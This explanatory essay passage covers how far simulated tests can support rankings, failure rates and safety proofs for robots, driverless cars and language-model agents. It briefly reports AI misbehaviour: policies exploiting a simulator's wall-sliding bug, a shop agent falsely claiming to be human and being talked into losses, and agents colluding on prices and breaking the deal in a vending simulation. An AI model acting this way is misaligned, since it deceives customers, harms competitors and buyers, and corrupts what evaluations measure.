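When a real robot failed, RoboBuilder's agent received a video of the attempt and could change both the robot's design and the simulator's settings. On the two easier levels, this raised the real-world success rate from 73 to 93 per cent. The method depends on failures being quick and safe to collect. The researchers spent about 240 hours building their 135 robots, or less than two hours on each, and failures such as a slipped gear injured no one.

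## What a simulated test can show: rankings, failure rates and guarantees

Developers can't improve a driverless taxi by letting it fail as often as RoboBuilder's robots did, so they have to learn what they can from simulated tests before anyone rides in it. How accurate the simulator must be depends on what they want to claim. To say that one version of the car drives better than another, they need only decision accuracy, which means the simulator ranks the two versions correctly. To say that the car crashes less than once in a million trips, they need a simulator that produces dangerous situations as often as real roads do. To prove that it will never run a red light, they need a model whose stated margins of error cover everything that can really happen.

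### Ranking robot policies

Robotics labs often have to choose between versions of a policy, and comparing them fairly on real hardware is slow. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested whether labs could use a simulator to choose. They ran six policies for up to 189 trials each on a real Google robot, which had to pick up a cola can, move one object next to another, and open or close drawers. They then repeated the tasks in a simulator called SIMPLER.

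They didn't try to copy the laboratory exactly. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements, pasted a photograph of the real room behind the scene, and recoloured the arm and some of the objects to match. On the can task, the success rates were:

| Policy | Real robot | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
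| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.976, where 1 would mean that simulated success rises in a straight line with real success. Yet SIMPLER ranks the top three policies in reverse order. The correlation is high mainly because the policies' success rates vary so much, from 13 to 92 per cent.

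Li and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the size of the error is the gap between their real success rates. MMRV takes the largest error for each policy and averages them. On the can task, the largest errors are 0.067, 0.054 and 0.067 for the top three policies and zero for the rest, so the MMRV is 0.031. These errors are small, and the simulator's order may even be right, because the first policy succeeded in 69 of its 75 real trials and the third in 64, a difference that could easily be luck.

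Across the three tasks, the correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. The usual shortcut, which checks how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308. SIMPLER can therefore replace many real trials early on, when some versions of a policy are much better than others, but it is less useful for choosing between the last few good ones.

The absolute success rates were much less reliable. Octo-Base moved objects correctly in 35 per cent of real trials but only 4 per cent of simulated ones. The barely trained version of RT-1 succeeded in 14 per cent of the simulated drawer tasks, where the score counted only whether the drawer moved. Staff stopped its real drawer trials after two attempts because they feared it would damage the robot.

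Randomization, which helps in training, made the test worse. When Li and colleagues averaged results over scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and textures, the correlation fell to 0.778, because unfamiliar scenes hurt some policies' performance more than others'. Octo-Base was so sensitive that changing the simulated arm's colours could raise its success on the can task from zero to 29 per cent. When the researchers checked this by covering the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's, as the simulator had predicted.

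All six policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so they had no opportunity to exploit bugs in SIMPLER, but policies trained in the simulator that later tests them can learn to do so. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared navigation policies in a real space and a virtual copy of it, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between simulated and real success. One reason was that the policies had learned to slide along walls they bumped into, which the simulator allowed. Tuning the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844, though the researchers chose the settings to maximize that figure. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and a standard set of simulated tasks, and 0.895 when the simulation matched the real experiments.

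### Testing inside generated video

Building a simulated cabinet by hand takes a lot of work, so several groups now test policies inside world models that generate video. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, and the world model then generates what the robot's cameras would show next.

Google DeepMind tested robot policies in Veo, its video generator, after training it further on robot data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The researchers checked these and other predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

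The researchers also tested their best policy in altered scenes, with a different background, added small or large toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The world model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would do the most harm. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because they tried so few kinds of change.

*DreamDojo* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports an even higher correlation of 0.995 and an MMRV of 0.003. The test used 20 scenes of a single task, in which a robot packs fruit into a bag, and versions of one policy saved at different points in training. Unlike Veo, DreamDojo often overestimated absolute success rates, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty in generating subtle failures.

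In a later test, DreamDojo tended to rank worse policies above better ones. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models on 20 two-armed tasks with five policies each. DreamDojo's correlation with the reference results averaged −0.307, while the best model averaged 0.597. The reference was a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, rather than a real robot, but its results were consistent across repeated runs, with a correlation of 0.942. The scores also depend on how the researchers adapted each world model to the tasks.

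Both DreamDojo results could be right. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement depends on which policies researchers test, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states. Small technical choices can also change the ranking. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA when generating each image in only two steps, the reverse of the policies' real order.

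High correlations can also come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. But its world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policies never responded to a generated image. If those actions came from the real sessions, the model was reconstructing how the sessions ended, and someone had to run the robot first. *PlayWorld* (2026) let its policies respond to generated images and reports a correlation of 0.88. It used only 20 real runs per policy, so the real success rates were uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

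Finding a dangerous failure requires less accuracy than ranking policies, because developers can check the failure afterwards. The Google DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards and looked for bad behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand. It also closed a laptop, as instructed, with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team then set up similar scenes with real robots and props and saw the same behaviour. A false alarm would have taken only an afternoon with a robot to rule out. But if the search had found nothing, the policy could still have been unsafe.

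### Where and why a policy fails

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still mislead developers about what to fix. In a RoboTwin task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66 per cent of the reference runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, so a team relying on it would have worked on placing when grasping was the larger problem.

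Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that make a policy fail. They found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Two of the seven world models predicted a fall of only 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better. Across all pairs and models, 95 per cent of the predicted changes were too small.

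These scenes resemble the edge of a disk in pinball, where a tiny difference decides whether the ball hits or misses. A world model that smooths over such differences will make policies look more robust than they are. This may have little effect on an average over easy scenes, but it matters a lot when estimating how often a reliable robot fails, because most of its failures happen in scenes like these.

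### Correcting a simulated success rate

If the simulated success rate is consistently wrong, a few real trials can correct it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs n scenes in both the simulator and reality, and many more, N, in the simulator alone. In its basic form, the estimate is

(simulated success over N scenes) + (real minus simulated success over the n paired scenes)

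Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 scenes that the team also runs on the robot, it succeeds 78 per cent of the time in simulation and 60 per cent in reality. The estimate of its real success rate is 80 + (60 − 78) = 62 per cent. The simulator's bias cancels out, provided the paired scenes are a fair sample of the rest.

The method saved over 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials needed for a given precision. The saving is modest because it depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes a policy will fail in, not just how many. With unlimited simulated runs and the best possible weighting, the share of trials saved is roughly the square of the correlation between paired real and simulated results, so a 25 per cent saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

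The correction doesn't help with rare failures. If a robot fails once in 10,000 real runs, 50 paired trials will almost certainly contain no failures. Automatic scoring makes this worse. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* tested its automatic judge on 24 successful and 24 failed episodes from real robots. The judge marked six of the failures as successes and made no other mistakes. A judge with that error rate would miss a quarter of the failures even in a perfect simulator.

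### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without failing. If it fails with probability p in each run, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes 1,000 runs without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. After a million runs without a failure, the limit falls to about 3 in a million.

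The rule bounds the failure rate only in the environment where the runs took place. Suppose a simulated taxi completes a million trips without a crash, but the simulator has no floods. In reality, one trip in 10,000 comes to a flooded road, and half the time the car drives in. Its real failure rate is at least 50 in a million, about 17 times the bound of 3 in a million. If the team then simulates a billion trips without a crash in the same simulator, the bound falls to 3 in a billion, but the real rate doesn't change.

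Even when a simulator includes a hazard, estimating the collision rate requires knowing how often that hazard occurs on real streets. Engineers often simulate a hazard far more often than it occurs and then adjust the result to match its real frequency. Suppose engineers assume that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 trips, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1 per cent of simulated cases. Their estimate is one collision per million trips. If pedestrians really step out once in 2,000 trips, the true figure is five per million.

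Real records can also give a rough idea of how much a simulator is missing. A statistical rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type as the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events seen. If a fleet has logged 20,000 unusual events, and 60 of them are the only examples of their type, about 0.3 per cent of future unusual events will be of types the fleet hasn't logged. The estimate assumes that conditions on the streets stay the same, and it doesn't show what the new events will be or how dangerous they are.

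### How far a car must drive

Testing only on real roads avoids the problem of omitted hazards but takes too long. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to safety*, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

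Measuring the death rate itself takes much longer. A count of k deaths has a relative uncertainty of roughly 1.96/√k, so an estimate within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

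Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from 2025, one researcher objected that any developer would take many precautions, which already give some confidence in the vehicle. He and his colleagues had instead calculated how much a record of safe driving adds to that initial confidence.

For example, suppose a car is either ten times safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and it has driven 100 million miles without a death. The safer car would do this about 90 per cent of the time and the dangerous one about 11 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 89 per cent confident that the car is the safer kind, and someone who started at 90 per cent should now be nearly 99 per cent confident. Simulated tests can justify a higher starting point, but only to the extent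 that people have reason to trust the simulator. As the researcher also said, strong claims remain hard to prove, and people's final confidence depends heavily on where they started.

### Waymo's simulator and its record

Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven more than 20 billion simulated miles. If the rule of three applied to simulated miles, 20 billion without a death would show that the cars were about 70 times safer than human drivers. Waymo has not claimed this, and it has used its simulator mainly to answer narrower questions.

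In a 2021 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started it. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the rest, someone hit it from behind. The results show that the car would not have repeated these people's mistakes, but not which new mistakes it would make, since every case began with a human error.

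Many other questions depend on how people react to the car. In 2023, Waymo started a public competition for simulated road users. Each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures statistical accuracy, based on how closely those versions match what happened in measures such as speed, distance to other road users, collisions and driving off the road. But the recordings contain only one version of each event, so they cannot show what a cyclist would have done if the car had braked a second later, which developers need to know to test a new version of the driving software.

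Waymo's cars have a very good safety record on real roads. Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues, most of them at Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven with no one at the wheel by January 2025. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had on comparable roads (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent). An earlier study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer injury claims. By early 2026, Waymo was reporting a similar reduction in serious crashes across well over 100 million miles.

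Waymo has still driven too few miles to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In February 2026 it reported a total of nearly 200 million miles, less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need even if no one had died. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including two crashes in 2025 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

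Several failures also went undetected in simulation. In autumn 2025, officials in Austin reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software to fix the problem and later issued a recall, but the schools reported further cases after the update. In December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars asked remote staff for confirmation at once that the replies came late and cars blocked the streets. Simulating one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this backlog.

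In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for the human driver comes from a simulated test, so its accuracy depends on how well the model represents an attentive driver.

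Waymo has reduced serious crashes in several large cities without simulating anyone's brain, which Timothy Lee had thought would be necessary to simulate a police officer directing traffic. But Waymo's record doesn't show that simulation alone would have been enough, because the company also tested on public roads for years with a person ready to take over, and it used what it learned there to decide what to simulate. This fits Lee's broader argument that simulators depend on real data.

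Waymo has since tried to simulate events that its cars have rarely or never met. In February 2026, it announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. The model can produce camera and laser-sensor data for a tornado or an elephant in the road. However, someone still has to think of each event to simulate, and there are too few real encounters with such events to check whether the simulated data is accurate.

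### What regulators check

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow simulated tests only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving contain a similar framework. Assessors look at what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces measurements, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the relevant roads and conditions. The manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

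Checks like these should catch a simulator with the wrong braking distance on wet roads, because a test track can reproduce a wet road. They are less likely to catch the overload that followed San Francisco's power cut, because no physical test would have included hundreds of cars sending requests for help at once. The EU also requires manufacturers to report safety problems once the cars are in use, and such failures are likely to be discovered that way. The United States doesn't require equivalent checks on simulators, so Waymo's US record provides no evidence about whether the checks work.

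### Proving that a system is safe

Some researchers want more than a low failure rate. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that developers should have to provide evidence that their systems do. They propose a family of methods that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

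The world model can assign probabilities to different futures instead of predicting just one. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it can give a range of possibilities that the proof must cover. The verifier then has to account for every state the system might reach. Such a proof covers infinitely many possible runs, which no number of simulated tests can do.

In a chaotic system, the set of reachable states grows quickly. Suppose the pinball team wants to prove that a ball among the disks won't drain within ten bounces, and knows the ball's path to within 0.1 mm. That uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so after four bounces it is wider than a disk. The set then includes some paths that hit the next disk and others that miss it. Before long it includes a path that drains, and the verifier can prove only that the ball is somewhere on the board.

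The verifier's own approximations can make the set grow even faster. Programs often enclose the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box with upright sides. If the real set is a square and the system turns it by 45 degrees, the new box has to be about 1.4 times as wide. The program then applies the next turn to that whole box and encloses the result in a bigger one. After eight turns, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. A better choice of shape would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help with the pinball, where the real set itself is growing.

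Feedback can stop this growth, as it did in the fish pond, where the manager corrected each deviation he measured. If his count is never off by more than m, the next deviation is at most 2m, plus a margin ε for errors in the model. With m and ε both equal to 0.001, a population within 0.003 of the target will still be within 0.003 after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The manager is able to make the correction this requires. This guarantee holds even though the system is chaotic and he could not predict the uncontrolled population ten steps ahead.

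Chaos therefore rules out only some guarantees. Engineers can hope to prove that a controller keeps a system within safe limits if it observes and corrects the system faster than errors grow. They cannot prove much about what happens after the controller loses control of the system, except for probabilities that they can justify in some other way.

Even the fish-pond proof holds only if the margins are right. If a disease that the model omits kills a tenth of the fish, the deviation is far larger than ε, and the proof does not cover what happens next. Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection to the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that applying them to physical objects depends on models and measurements that nobody can prove correct. He also thought that the most serious threats from AI involve systems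 too complex to model well, and that AI was unlikely to solve this problem soon enough to help.

Supporters of proofs had suggested, for example, that a machine that makes DNA to order could refuse any sequence not proven safe. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require a model of how it affects the human body, which is far beyond present biology. This would be difficult even if the body were not chaotic. The machine could provably refuse everything on a list of known pathogens, but that is a weaker guarantee, because somebody could design a pathogen that isn't on the list.

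Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to critics in 2025. She and other supporters say they never promised certainty about the physical world, because the guarantees are always relative to a model. The model only has to cover a particular use, and it can leave out detail if its margins are wide enough. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft controls using models they know are incomplete.

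This is a good answer for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers have long records from which to set the margins. But much of Dickson's point still holds, because the strength of a guarantee then depends on evidence for the model, which comes from measurements and tests, with all their limits. A wide margin also makes a system more cautious, and a driverless car that allowed for every movement a pedestrian could physically make would hardly ever drive past one.

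Supporters also propose monitoring the real system and switching to a simple backup controller when the measurements contradict the model. A DNA machine can shut itself down at once with little harm, but a car's backup controller has to be able to drive, because stopping in the middle lane of a motorway is dangerous.

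## Simulating people, markets and software for language-model agents

Language-model agents fix programs, answer customers and place orders, so their environments consist mostly of text and software. Some of that software is easier to reproduce than a robot's surroundings, because a copy of a program behaves exactly like the original. The people the agents deal with are harder to reproduce. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, left most of them out, but developers now often train and test agents with a simulated customer or competitor, usually another language model.

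### Copied, scripted and improvised worlds

The most faithful environments contain real software. To train a programming agent, developers copy a software project into a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer where mistakes can't damage anything else, and give the agent a bug to fix. The project's own code determines what happens when the agent changes a line, and tests check whether the fix works. As with Go, the simulation uses the real rules, but the tests may be incomplete and the agent can't ask the colleague who reported the bug any questions.

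Preparing sandboxes by hand is slow. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that automate it. In Scale-SWE, one AI agent sets up the project, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem description. In CLI-Gym, agents break working systems to create faults for training.

Developers can't copy an airline's booking system, and the airline wouldn't want a half-trained agent making thousands of bookings on the real one. *Agent World Model* (2026) therefore generates 1,000 small imitation worlds, each made of program code and a database, and trains agents on 1,024 running copies at a time. The database keeps a world consistent, so an order that the agent cancels stays cancelled, but only events written into the code can happen. *Agent-World* (2026) tries to keep its invented worlds realistic by starting from descriptions of real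 software tools. It also mentions a platform called ARE, in which events happen whether or not the agent acts.

A language model can simulate the whole environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), the agent sends a command and a language model writes a plausible reply, with no booking system or database behind it. Creating a new environment therefore takes little more than a written description. But if the agent cancels an order, the order stays cancelled only if the model keeps track of it.

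Most of these systems generate worlds without learning from how the agent does in them. *SPADE* (2026) instead trains the environment designer and the agent together. The designer writes environments as Python programs, and its reward depends on how much a hint would have helped the agent. This should favour problems just beyond the agent's ability, though they need not resemble the problems it will face in real use.

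### How well a language model can play the world

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far an improvised environment drifts from the real one in *From Word to World*. They used five text environments that already existed as software, so they could check every reply. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. SciWorld is a simple science laboratory, TextWorld is a text adventure, WebShop is an online shop, and StableToolBench tests single calls to software tools.

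The researchers trained two small language models to predict the environment's next reply. The training data consisted of recorded GPT-4o runs in the first four environments (40,000 in each of the first three and 70,000 in the shop) and 160,000 recorded calls for StableToolBench. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

To test longer runs, they let seven agents act inside the trained model, recorded their actions, and replayed those actions in the real environment. The last column below gives the success rate of the replays divided by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. The figures are for the model based on Qwen2.5-7B.

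| Environment | Replies predicted exactly | Success in real environment | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | – | – | – |

Replaying is a strict test because the actions are fixed in advance, so the agent can't adapt when the real environment responds differently from the simulation. More than nine in ten replays still succeeded. If every inexact reply in TextWorld had made the run fail, only about 3 per cent of ten-step runs would have succeeded (0.706¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Many of the inexact replies described the right situation in different words, and others probably concerned things the agent didn't need.

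Errors in these worlds also grow differently from errors in pinball. A drawer is open or shut, and an order number is right or wrong, so there is usually no tiny error for the system to amplify. Instead, the chance that something important has already gone wrong grows with each step. If a harmful error occurs with probability q at each step, a run of n steps avoids one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This has the same form as Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma and contains no Lyapunov exponent. Long runs can still fail, but making q ten times smaller allows runs about ten times as long, whereas making the initial error ten times smaller in a chaotic system adds only a fixed number of steps.

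The shop had the lowest ratio. Agents succeeded in 21.8 per cent of simulated shopping trips, and 20.1 per cent of the replays succeeded, so the simulator was only slightly too optimistic on average. Both figures were well below the 30.2 per cent that agents achieved in the real shop. The simulator had to make up search results because it lacked a full list of the shop's stock, and agents apparently found fewer suitable products in these than in real results. When Li and colleagues started runs from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

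That result suggests that missing information was the main problem, since in a chaotic system a better starting state would only have delayed the drift. But shopping trips are short, and the reported rise is for one agent, so the experiment can't rule out slower drift over hundreds of steps. The one-step scores also fit this explanation. The simulator scored almost perfectly in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where it received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed cupboards. It had no such description in the other three environments.

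The simulator was also less reliable with agents unlike the one it had learned from. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, every simulated TextWorld run succeeded, but only 69 per cent of the replays did. In a separate SciWorld test with less training data, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when all the recordings came from GPT-4o and 0.81 when they came from four different agents. An agent's behaviour changes during training, so a simulator built from one agent's recordings could become less accurate as training goes on.

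Simulated experience was still useful. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated runs did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. But the simulator had itself learned from 40,000 real runs, so this saved less real experience than it seems to. The simulator also helped agents check a purchase before paying, after which they couldn't undo it. GPT-4-turbo's success rate in the shop rose from 17.7 per cent to 33.3 with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 with up to 50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest success rate, two checks raised it only from 61 to 62 per cent, which could be luck.

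### Customers who are too helpful

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model as the customer, because what customers will say can't be looked up the way a shop's stock can. One of the best known is τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings and online orders. The simulated customer receives written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

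Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8 per cent with one of them.

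The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. People often wrote something like "I need help with a return" and waited for questions, while the models playing customers tended to supply the name, email address and order number at once. Short messages made up 1 per cent of GPT-4o's and 29 per cent of people's, and polite messages made up 49 per cent of GPT-4o's and 15 per cent of people's. When a conversation went badly, people complained that it was ridiculous, but the models politely tried another approach.

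Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons into a score out of 100. If M is the model's rate for some behaviour and H is the human rate, the score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

For short messages, GPT-4o would score 100 × 2/30, or about 7. The overall index averages four groups of these scores with two other scores, one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how the customer rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. A prompt based on the study's findings made one model behave more like a person in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

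Customers also considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses much of what matters to people. But customers can be wrong too, because someone who has received a refund may not know that the airline's rules forbade it. A company training an agent would need both the automatic check and customers' judgments.

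The participants in the human baseline were acting, with no real flight or money at stake, and most were English speakers in the United States. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do the retail tasks. Switching the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success rate on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were poorest as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

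A fixed bias of 14 points would do little harm to a comparison between two agents, but a bias that varied by task could reverse their ranking, for example if one agent was better at moderate tasks and the other at hard ones. Training is riskier than testing because an agent that practises only with customers who volunteer their order numbers does not need to ask for them, and so may not learn to. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

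### A simulated business and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tested agents in simulated and real businesses. In its simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine for a year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the best models have made.

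In 2025, the company and Anthropic had an AI agent run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a time it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

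For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. In its second *Project Vend* report (2025), Anthropic says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most useful changes. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

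One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents liked the idea until someone told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. A simulator with onion suppliers but without this law could have let the agents profit from the contract. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

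Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. The same kind of agent could therefore look competent or hopeless depending on its customers.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna predicted it could do so within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely. By September, Luna had $60,000 left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

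Some of Luna's mistakes had little to do with markets. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written, then dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People also corrected for some of Luna's errors. The clerk sometimes ignored an instruction to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended, so a simulated employee who always obeyed would have made that instruction look more harmful than it was.

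These cases don't show whether models would rank the same in a real shop as they do on Vending-Bench, because Project Vend changed the model, tools and instructions together, and Andon Market sells different goods to different people. But real customers can contribute to a simulator. The second version of Vending-Bench includes lessons from real vending machines. Andon Labs had seven of these by August 2025, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

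The simulation has also produced behaviour that requires more than one agent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Nobody programmed the price agreement, so a simulator can reveal strategies its builders didn't write. It remains unclear whether human shopkeepers would make and break the same agreement.

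### The same songs, different hits

A shop doesn't need to predict what each customer will do. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two songs, each independently and with equal probability. There is about a 95 per cent chance that the first song's share will be between 47 and 53 per cent. A simulator with the right average probability can therefore predict the crowd's split closely, even if, as some argue, chaos in the brain makes each individual unpredictable.

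This reasoning fails when people copy one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs' names. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

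All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, but they produced different hits. One song that ranked 26th when people chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. When the website listed songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of other people's choices, the results became more unequal and harder to predict.

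A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how this can happen. An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After 1,000 draws, the share of red balls is equally likely to be almost any value between 0 and 100 per cent. It then barely changes, because each new ball is a tiny part of the total.

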